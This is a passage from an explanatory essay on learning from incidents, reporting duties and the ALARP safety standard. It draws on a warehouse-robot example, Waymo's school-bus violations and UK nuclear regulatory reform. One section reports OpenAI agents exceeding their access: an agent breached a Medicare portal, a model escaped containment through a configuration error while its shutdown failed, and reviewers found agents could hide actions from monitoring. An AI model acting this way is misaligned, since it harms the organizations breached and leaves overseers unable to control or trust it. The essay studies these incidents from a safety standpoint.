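An incident can change what the warehouse company must do even if the robots never exceeded their cost limit. Suppose in March 2027 a robot swings a trolley round a corner and crushes a picker's foot. The cost function counts only contact with the robot itself, so the log for that shift shows a cost of zero. But the company now knows its trolleys can injure people. If another trolley hurts somebody in June, a court will ask what the company did after the first injury.

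The date of knowledge for the trolley hazard can therefore be no later than the March accident. A court could choose an earlier date if pickers had been reporting near misses since the autumn, or if the maker had warned its customers in January. One accident barely changes an estimate of the average number of injuries, but it can reveal a way people can get hurt that nobody had considered.

### What to do after an incident

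The supervisor should first stop every robot that pushes trolleys, not just the one that hurt the picker. After an accident with a human driver, the company can take that driver off the job, but the robots all run the same policy, so any of them could make the same mistake. Robots that don't push trolleys can keep working.

Somebody then has to save the evidence before an engineer restarts the robot or installs an update. A useful checklist is *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, sent to the robotaxi company Waymo. It asked for the exact software version, video from 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, any exchange with a remote assistant, and a reconstruction of the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. The warehouse should keep the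 equivalent records, plus a copy of the policy as it was on the day of the incident.

British employers also have to report some accidents. If the picker has broken a bone in the foot other than a toe, the company must notify the authorities without delay and send a report within 10 days. If a lesser injury keeps the picker from normal work for more than seven days, the company must report it within 15 days.

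Engineers can test a suspected cause in a simulator. If they are right, recreating the conditions should reproduce the accident, and removing the cause should prevent it. They should also check whether the same cause explains earlier near misses, because several faults can produce similar accidents.

The engineers must then ask whether the cost function covered this harm. If it did, and the robot took the risk anyway, the limit d may be too high. If a faulty sensor missed the contact, the logs record less harm than occurred. If the cost function never covered trolleys, lowering d is the wrong remedy.

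A lasting fix, such as a new cost function and a retrained policy, takes time to build and test. Until it is ready, the company needs a temporary measure, such as capping the speed of robots with trolleys at walking pace. The company should write down who may lift the cap and what evidence that person needs.

The company should also decide in advance how to tell whether the remedy worked. If trolleys used to knock somebody about once a month, for example, it should wait for about three months without a knock before calling the remedy a success. It should share what it learns with the pickers, its other sites and the robots' maker, who can warn other customers.

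### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, a driverless car company, had a problem of this kind in 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is out. Some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on while the arm was still out. US regulators don't apply ALARP, but the public documents show unusually clearly what Waymo learned and when.

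Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move off. Whatever training method Waymo used, this resembles a badly chosen cost function, because the software gave too much weight to not blocking the bus and too little to staying still.

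Waymo noticed the problem quickly. On 22 September its own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

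The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (17 October 2025) after learning of the incident from one media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

The Atlanta report prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to review its bus camera footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had not reported anything. The district eventually found 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

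Waymo could have learned of some of these from the tickets it received by post. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had paid every ticket on time. But an accounts department can pay a fine without telling the engineers, so the warehouse company should make sure that compensation claims reach the people who maintain its safety case.

### The missing interim measure

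Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November, the first day of the rollout, to reassure it about the software updates. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports five more violations since then. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The rollout hadn't finished when these five violations happened, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The violations therefore don't prove that the correction failed, but Waymo had given its assurance too early.

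The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. This refusal was the weakest part of Waymo's response, because it knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses and let them keep driving at the hours when children were most likely to be there.

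Waymo had an argument for carrying on. At the time of the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If its passengers had switched to human drivers for eight hours a day, pedestrians might have been worse off. But Waymo could have answered much of that objection with a narrower measure, such as keeping its cars away from scheduled bus stops during those hours. To reject even this measure under ALARP, it would have had to show that the measure was grossly disproportionate.

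Waymo handled a later problem more cautiously. After trouble at freeway construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes (Waymo, 2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The return may still have been too soon. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after its cars entered closed sections, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report.

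### Violations after the fix

On 10 December 2025 Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the fix, so the recall mainly put the fault and its cause on the public record.

The recall report also contained a sign that the diagnosis was incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before the August release must also have had another cause.

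In December Waymo spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses, and a district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that the Austin total had reached 22 by 19 December. By the middle of January it was at least 24.

Waymo said that its performance had improved materially since the update. The Austin figures are too small to show whether it had. Before the update, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded about eight in the two months afterwards, leaving out about three weeks of school holidays. It recorded five. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about a one in five chance of recording five or fewer.

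One of the new violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The November correction could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. But NHTSA had asked Waymo on 3 December to explain the role of remote assistants at stopped buses, so the company had reason to check that part of the system before the January violation.

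Waymo stressed that none of the violations had led to a collision, but that is weak evidence that the manoeuvre was safe. Even if one such pass in 50 ended in a collision, there would be a 62% chance of seeing 24 passes without one.

The district's police official also complained that the cars "were not learning", whereas ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same software drives the whole fleet and encounters thousands of school buses a week. But shared software should also help a fleet improve faster, since one good correction reaches every car.

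### The regulator returns in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

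Both statements can be true. The period after the fix lasted much longer than the three months before it, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't work out the rate. Waymo's record since March is better evidence of improvement than anything it offered in January. Even at half the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded more than ten violations in the school weeks since then.

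Waymo probably fixed most of the problem, but only several months after it had told the district that the updates were in place. It detected the first fault well and corrected it quickly, but it did not contain the risk in the meantime, and it settled on one cause when there was already evidence of others in the numbers.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Most of the cases were from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to the magazine Information Age.

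Either OpenAI knew about the breach in June and was far too slow to tell the people affected, or it found out later because its monitoring missed the breach when it happened. The second explanation is plausible because the company had been reviewing its models' past activity since another incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In either case, Australian officials lost about three months in which they could have checked their own systems.

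OpenAI acted to contain the risk after the July incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and examined each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The company also found a gap in its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as ALARP does.

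OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. People who worry about the price of a moving standard can fairly cite that figure, but it also makes it harder for a similar developer to argue that such monitoring isn't practicable.

The August measures were not enough. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found.

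Outside reviewers had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. The evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that agents could have exploited one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes OpenAI's current arrangements. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

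Most of these changes correspond to something that went wrong. The central stop, for example, addresses the failed shutdown in September. The company has also begun writing safety cases for training, although OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes rigorous ones as an aspiration. Its early guidelines cover how to investigate incidents, which should make it harder to leave an old safety argument unchanged after a new failure.

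### Who must report what, and how fast

Companies don't have to report every incident, and the deadlines differ. The main rules for AI systems in the EU, automated vehicles in the US and frontier models in California are as follows.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
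| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, to NHTSA | Crashes in which the automated system was in use during the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian; monthly for most lesser ones |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

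Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, since a hurried update could destroy the evidence. Like Article 72's monitoring duty, the duties in Article 73 have formally applied since August 2026 but will have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

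The American order dates from 2021. The deadlines above come from its third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, and the order may have been amended since. The Californian law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as TensorFeed explains. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

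These rules would have missed much of what happened in Waymo's and OpenAI's cases. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so Waymo did not have to report cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA had to ask about those incidents separately. The Medicare breach apparently injured nobody, so it would probably fall outside California's definition unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

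A company that investigates only the incidents it must report will learn too little. The warehouse should set a lower threshold for its own inquiries and investigate, for example, any contact that causes pain, any failed emergency stop and any near miss that a picker reports.

### Learning from other companies' incidents

The judge in Stokes held that an employer must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge. That knowledge includes published reports of accidents at other firms. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) describes a 2023 accident in North Carolina in which a Tesla struck a 17-year-old who had just got off a school bus. After that accident, any company planning to run driverless cars near schools could have known that stopped buses needed special attention.

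An account of the cause is more useful to other firms than a count of incidents. A competitor can use Waymo's recall report to check whether its own software might treat a waiting car as an obstruction. Warehouse robots trained to keep out of the way of forklifts could have the same fault, since a robot might move to clear the aisle while a picker is still crossing in front of it.

OpenAI's disclosures have a similar effect on other AI developers. A competitor that has read about a shutdown mechanism failing when staff needed it can hardly claim later that it had no reason to test its own. Companies may be reluctant to publish failures that embarrass them and help their competitors. Compulsory reporting reduces that disadvantage, and regulators can reduce it further by publishing the causes without naming the company.

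### Harm too rare or too severe to learn from

A company can learn from incidents only if they happen often enough to study and someone is still able to act on them afterwards. Suppose each of five AI developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is a 95% chance that none of them will cause one in ten years. If the risk were ten times lower, that chance would be 99.5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two levels of risk apart, and the harm from a single catastrophe would far outweigh the value of the information it provided.

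Near misses can help people prevent the harm they fear if both have the same cause. The bus cameras gave Waymo a chance to correct a dangerous fault before it hurt a child. But preventing one way a disaster could happen may leave others possible, as OpenAI found in September. More capable models may also cause disasters in ways that no earlier incident revealed.

Sometimes a company must act before any incident. When OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools, without waiting for it to cause harm. Under ALARP, a very large possible harm can justify a large sacrifice even when its probability is small, but each case should still weigh the definite burden of the precautions against a harm that might never happen.

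Some precautions are cheap, such as a drill in which the warehouse blocks a robot's main sensor in a closed aisle, orders an emergency stop and times how long the robots take to stop. If the stop fails, the company learns about the fault without anyone getting hurt, and its date of knowledge is the day of the drill.

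## Reopening the decision when a new control measure appears

A company may learn from an incident, a supplier or a trade magazine about a control measure that it once refused or had never heard of. Whatever it decided before, it then has to weigh the measure against the risk as both now stand.

### Running the calculation twice

Suppose a larger company runs robots at 50 warehouses, where 2,000 pickers work. From the maker's combined records, it estimates that the robots will cause 0.08 deaths a year, or one every twelve and a half years. A supplier offers a proximity sensor that would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, and the robots have five years of work left. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit of the sensor is

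0.05 × 5 × £2 million = £0.5 million.

The £2 million reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

The supplier charges £6 million to fit the sensor to every robot. That is 12 times the benefit, so the company may be able to defend refusing to buy it. A few weeks later, a rival supplier offers an equally good sensor for £0.6 million. The cost is now 1.2 times the benefit, so the company has to fit the sensor.

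Only the price has changed between the two dates. The robots, their policy and the cost limit d are the same, so a company that looked only at d would have had no reason to reconsider.

### How large a ratio justifies refusal

British law doesn't specify how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. Under a withdrawn Health and Safety Executive circular on major hazards, rejecting a measure required a cost-to-benefit ratio of at least 1 or 2 where the risk was close to broadly acceptable, rising to at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors used their judgment between those levels.

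The pickers' average risk of death from the robots is 0.08 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 25,000 a year, which lies between the two levels. A ratio of 1.2 would not justify refusal at any level of risk, because HSE thought that even 2 might not differ significantly from 1 once inspectors allowed for uncertainty. A ratio of 12 would probably justify refusal at this level of risk. For ratios in between, at prices from £1 million to £5 million, the company and its inspector could reasonably disagree.

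*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites, describes another set of factors. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested them to a public inquiry. He proposed a factor of no more than three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two when the risk was low and around ten when it was higher. On Locke's figure, the company could refuse the sensor at any price above £1.5 million. Neither set of factors is law, so a company would be unwise to justify a refusal by a ratio of 4 or 5 alone.

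The estimates behind the ratio also need checking. HSE warned that the estimated frequency of an accident can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the robots are ten times as dangerous as the company thinks, the ratio at the original price falls from 12 to 1.2. The company should repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions and see whether the result still supports refusing the measure.

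The company must not overstate the costs either. If technicians can fit the sensors during the annual maintenance shutdown, then under ONR's approach the company could count the cost of any days the work adds, but not of the whole shutdown.

The benefit of £0.5 million is also too low, because it leaves out injuries. If the sensor would also prevent three serious injuries over the five years, valued at £100,000 each, the benefit rises to £0.8 million and the ratio at the original price falls to 7.5, which makes refusal much harder to defend.

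The company must also consider fitting the sensor to only some of the robots. Suppose a fifth of them push trolleys, and fitting it to those alone would bring 60% of the benefit.

| Where the company fits the sensor | Cost | Ratio, counting deaths only | Ratio, counting serious injuries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing robots, at the first price | £6 million | 12 | 7.5 |
| Existing trolley robots only, at the first price | £1.2 million | 4 | 2.5 |
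| A new fleet of the same size, with ten years of work ahead | £2 million | 2 | 1.25 |
| All existing robots, at the rival's price | £0.6 million | 1.2 | 0.75 |

So the company should probably equip the trolley robots even at the first price. This strengthens its case for not equipping the others, since that would cost the remaining £4.8 million, 15 times the £0.32 million benefit.

ONR does not let duty holders rely on such a calculation alone. It also wants a reasoned account of what more the company could do and why it shouldn't do it. It does not accept a calculation as grounds for rejecting good practice unless the alternative is at least as safe. If HSE came to recognize the sensor as good practice for warehouse robots already in use, and took the same view as ONR, a ratio of 12 might no longer be enough to justify leaving it out.

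### Why old robots may carry more risk than new ones

A company that buys a new fleet can have the sensor built in at the factory for £2 million and use it for ten years. It may therefore have to buy the sensor for its new robots but, on the same day, not for all its old ones. HSE accepted this in its circular, even for a measure that had become good practice for every new plant.

This argument works only if the old robots retire on time. If the company keeps them for ten more years instead of five, the benefit doubles and the ratio falls from 12 to 6. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason for not making an improvement, but only if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. It also expects the duty holder to keep monitoring the equipment, and to stop using it if the risk becomes intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. The company should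 put the warehouse robots' retirement date in writing and, if it extends that date, reopen every refusal that depended on it.

A company could also try to gain from delay. Suppose it ignores the rival's offer for three years. With two years of work left, the sensor would prevent only 0.1 deaths, worth £0.2 million, and the ratio would have risen from 1.2 to 3. An inspector who knows the date of the offer can see that the case for refusal looks stronger only because the company left its pickers without the sensor for three years when it should have fitted it.

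### Fixed reviews and review triggers

Some industries review their safety cases at fixed intervals. Offshore operators in Britain must review theirs thoroughly at least every five years, and nuclear operators usually carry out a periodic safety review every ten. These intervals suit large installations that change slowly. If the warehouse company reviewed its robots every five years, and the rival's sensor came on sale just after a review, the company would retire the robots before the next one. Over that time, it could expect 0.25 deaths that the sensor would have prevented. With a yearly review, the longest delay would lead to 0.05 expected deaths.

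Scheduling a review doesn't guarantee a good one, either. In October 2026, ONR's annual report on the industry listed the periodic safety review at the Sizewell B power station as needing improvement, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

The company should therefore combine a yearly review with review triggers, which are events named in advance that oblige it to reopen a decision. It may then find that its refusal still stands, but it has to work out whether it does and write down the reason.

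The most useful trigger is often a price. When the company refuses a measure, it can work out the price below which it should reconsider. Sensors for the robots without trolleys would bring a benefit of £0.32 million, so at a factor of 10 the company should reconsider if their price falls below £3.2 million. The purchasing manager can check the price against that figure without knowing anything about robot policies.

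Some changes are too gradual to set off any trigger. Each month the aisles may get slightly busier and the sensor slightly cheaper. The yearly review is there to catch these changes.

### A record of what the company refused

Employers with five or more employees must record the significant findings of their risk assessments. No law requires a separate document to show that risks are ALARP, but a duty holder taken to court will have to produce evidence. ONR expects nuclear operators to document the reasons for their choice and every option they considered, including partial options and combinations.

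For the sensor, an entry in the warehouse company's file might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and option | 1 March 2028: proximity sensor for all robots |
| Present risk | 0.08 deaths and 1 serious injury a year |
| Benefit over five years | 0.25 deaths and 3 serious injuries prevented, worth £0.8 million |
| Sacrifice | £6 million, from a written quotation |
| Decision | Fit the sensor to the trolley robots; refuse it for the others, at a ratio of 15 |
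| Interim measure | Trolley robots keep to walking pace until they have the sensor |
| Reopen if | The price for the other robots falls below £3.2 million; the company extends their working life; one of them injures somebody whom the sensor would have protected; HSE or the maker recommends the sensor |
| Next review | 1 March 2029, by the operations director |

The interim measure follows ONR's advice that a simple, quick option can sometimes reduce the risk while the duty holder prepares a fuller one. The entry also protects the company. If a robot injures a picker in March and the rival's offer arrives in April, the company can use the entry to show what it knew in March and why it decided as it did.

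### The ratchet

Critics of ALARP object that a duty holder never finishes meeting the standard. Each new safeguard reopens the decision, and the result is nearly always more safety at more expense, so the requirements only increase.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) contains the fullest recent statement of this objection. The economist John Fingleton led a taskforce that the British government set up to find out why the country's nuclear projects cost so much and take so long. The taskforce concluded in November 2025 that ALARP sometimes ratchets up safety requirements in the nuclear industry, even when the benefits are negligible.

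One cause is the way good practice develops. The designers of a new plant add a safeguard, and inspectors and companies come to treat it as the minimum for the next plant, whose designers add something else. Requirements grow even though nobody has found that the risk is worse. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered its targets for radiation doses because companies had done better than they had to and average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

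Incentives also favor adding safeguards. People blame inspectors for accepting a design that later fails, but not for delaying one by a year. Companies often decide that it is easier to add another safeguard than to argue. Fingleton gives the example of an expensive filtration system added to the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor design during its British assessment. The system reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

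ONR's target for the dose to people living near a nuclear site shows how low the numbers can go. Under HSE's framework, a risk of death of 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk puts the chance of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

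The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 millisieverts, as much as four years at ONR's target. ONR does not require companies to reach the target at any cost, but Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors treat it as something to achieve.

Delay can also harm people whom the ALARP calculation leaves out, because it counts only the risks and sacrifices of the duty holder's own business. By Fingleton's estimate, one reactor at the Hinkley Point C power station could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year from burning gas, but the calculation excludes the people who would have benefited from cleaner air. A warehouse company, by contrast, can count the injuries from the forklift trucks that its robots would replace.

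*Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further than Fingleton and calls for the government to scrap ALARP. It points to about 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, and to similar reactors in France and Finland that cost 27% and 53% less. The figures are striking, but they don't show how much of the cost difference is due to ALARP. Fingleton accepts that regulation is only one factor in whether projects finish on time and within budget.

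### What already slows the ratchet

If a company does the ALARP calculation, it can refuse each further measure more easily as the risk falls. Once every robot has the sensor, the robots will cause 0.03 deaths a year. A second device that halved this would prevent 0.015 deaths a year, worth £0.15 million over five years. Counting deaths only, and using the high factor of 10, the company could refuse the second device at any price above £1.5 million, compared with £5 million for the first.

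The same calculation would probably have ruled out the reactor's filters. One ten-thousandth of the legal limit for the public is 0.0001 millisieverts a year. Even if 10,000 neighbours each avoided that dose, the filters would prevent 0.00005 deaths a year, worth £100. Multiplying that by ten gives £1,000 a year, which would not pay for an expensive system.

The ratchet in these cases therefore comes mostly from people who copy the latest design or give in to an inspector without weighing the benefit. Fingleton largely agrees, and wants duty holders to use cost-benefit analysis more often. ONR has acknowledged that companies' and regulators' interpretations of the duty have sometimes led to disproportionate results.

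But a company can win the argument and still lose a great deal of time and money. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool in the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually reached the right answer and accepted the original design, but the developer had already paid for the delay. Arguing early can work better. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new building.

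Leaving settled decisions alone until there is a reason to reopen them can reduce such disputes. In the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), nuclear companies, regulators and ministries agreed to keep to earlier positions wherever possible, unless the relevant circumstances have changed. Their examples of such changes are new requirements, new technology and lessons from operating experience elsewhere. A 90% fall in the price of a sensor would be a good reason to reopen a decision, as would an accident at another company, but an inspector's disagreement with a predecessor would not be enough alone.

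ONR applies a similar idea to reactor designs that a company builds more than once. If the overall risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the company makes a suitable case, it can generally base the next plant on the last one without justifying every choice again. It must still take account of what it learned from building and running the earlier plant. A warehouse company that adds ten identical robots a few months after a thorough assessment could sensibly do the same.

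In September 2026, ONR also published a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. It emphasizes that relevant good practice, the industry's name for good practice that fits the case, is a regulator's concept and does not appear in the law. Inspectors may draw on examples from other industries and countries. ONR says the policy does not lower the standard companies must meet. The policy should make it easier for a company to propose a different safeguard, but the company will still have to show that its risks are ALARP.

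### From gross disproportion to proportionality

Fingleton also recommends changing the test itself, through regulations under the 1974 Act. The new test would be whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, rather than whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. The factors would include the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it could harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure.

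They would also include whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity or limit how far it can go. That could matter well beyond nuclear power if the regulations covered every employer under the Act. For example, a company that wanted to use its new sensor to run robots faster could argue that keeping the robots at their old speed would limit a desirable activity.

For legal support, Fingleton cites paragraph 84 of the Supreme Court's judgment in Baker, the case about deafness in knitting factories. Lord Mance there called the test of gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which only requires employers to do all that is reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the recommendation as an attempt to give effect to this remark.

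Lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts. It probably doesn't, because the majority could decide the case without settling what had been reasonably practicable. ONR's guide of October 2025 still uses gross disproportion and cites Edwards. Until Parliament or a court settles the point, a company that refuses a measure because its cost slightly exceeds its benefit takes a considerable legal risk.

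The choice of test makes a large difference to when the company must buy the sensor. Counting deaths only, it would have to buy at these prices:

| Highest ratio at which the company must still buy | Price at which the sensor becomes due |
|---|---|
| 10, HSE's minimum at the boundary with unacceptable risk | £5 million |
| 3, Locke's upper figure for workers | £1.5 million |
| 2, HSE's cautious figure near broadly acceptable risk | £1 million |
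| 1, a simple comparison of cost and benefit | £0.5 million |

Fingleton does not propose a ratio of 1, and his list of factors leaves room for judgment. But if courts read "proportionate" as a ratio of 1, the company could refuse the rival's sensor at £0.6 million. It would have to buy once the price fell below £0.5 million, or sooner if it counted injuries. The reform would therefore delay the duty to buy the sensor, and the company would still have to watch the price.

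### The government's response

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) supported the taskforce's aims but was less definite about this change. In one passage the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that it would keep the test. In another it promised to clarify the legal definition of proportionality. It also promised to consult industry and trade unions, and not to reduce the protection of workers and the public. The promise on protection is hard to reconcile with a lower ratio, since some measures that employers must now adopt would no longer be required.

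*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) considers how much the wider programme might reduce regulatory independence. The government intends, for example, to let ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. In its October 2025 guide, ONR treated the need for decarbonization as outside its authority. If ONR gains the power to consider these factors, it could give weight to the harm from delay that Fingleton describes, but companies would also have a new argument for accepting more risk.

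The government meant to finish changing the legal test by the end of 2026, but progress has been slow. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports an assessment that found key clarifications on how to define risk were more than 90 days late by 30 September. The assessment, by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, also found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Britain has also changed its prime minister and chancellor since March. The whole programme is due to be completed by the end of 2027, if Parliament finds time for the legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

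ONR has been revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It consulted on them from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). The review covers some of the dose targets that Fingleton criticized, so anyone preparing a nuclear safety case should check for the new version before relying on the old numbers.

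### The American proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the radiation principle that ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. The argument largely concerns the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. If that is right, every reduction in dose lowers the risk.

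Critics of the model think it overstates the risk of low doses, and that below some threshold there may be no risk. If so, money spent on reducing doses below that threshold protects nobody. The model's defenders include the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow. They accept that the effects of low doses are uncertain, but consider the model the best tool available for protecting the public. The British government took their side in March and ruled out revising either the model or the legal dose limits.

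Uncertainty about the harm from low doses is a better reason to spend less on reducing them than to drop ALARA. The principle already takes economic and social factors into account, so a tiny and doubtful benefit can justify only a small expense. Critics argue more convincingly that inspectors and companies do not apply it that way in practice.

Without ALARA, an operator that kept doses below the legal limits would have much less reason to reduce them further. Of all these reforms, removing ALARA would come closest to making a fixed number enough. But a public authority sets the legal dose limit and can lower it if new evidence appears, and the operator has to keep doses below it for as long as the site runs. No such authority sets or revises a cost limit d, and a robot that met it in training may not meet it at work.

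### Whether a number could settle the matter in Britain

Fingleton's taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which the law would treat a risk as ALARP. A safe harbour would have given companies the certainty they want, but on balance the taskforce decided against it. Instead, it recommended that the government direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The government asked an expert panel to consider whether such a direction would be appropriate.

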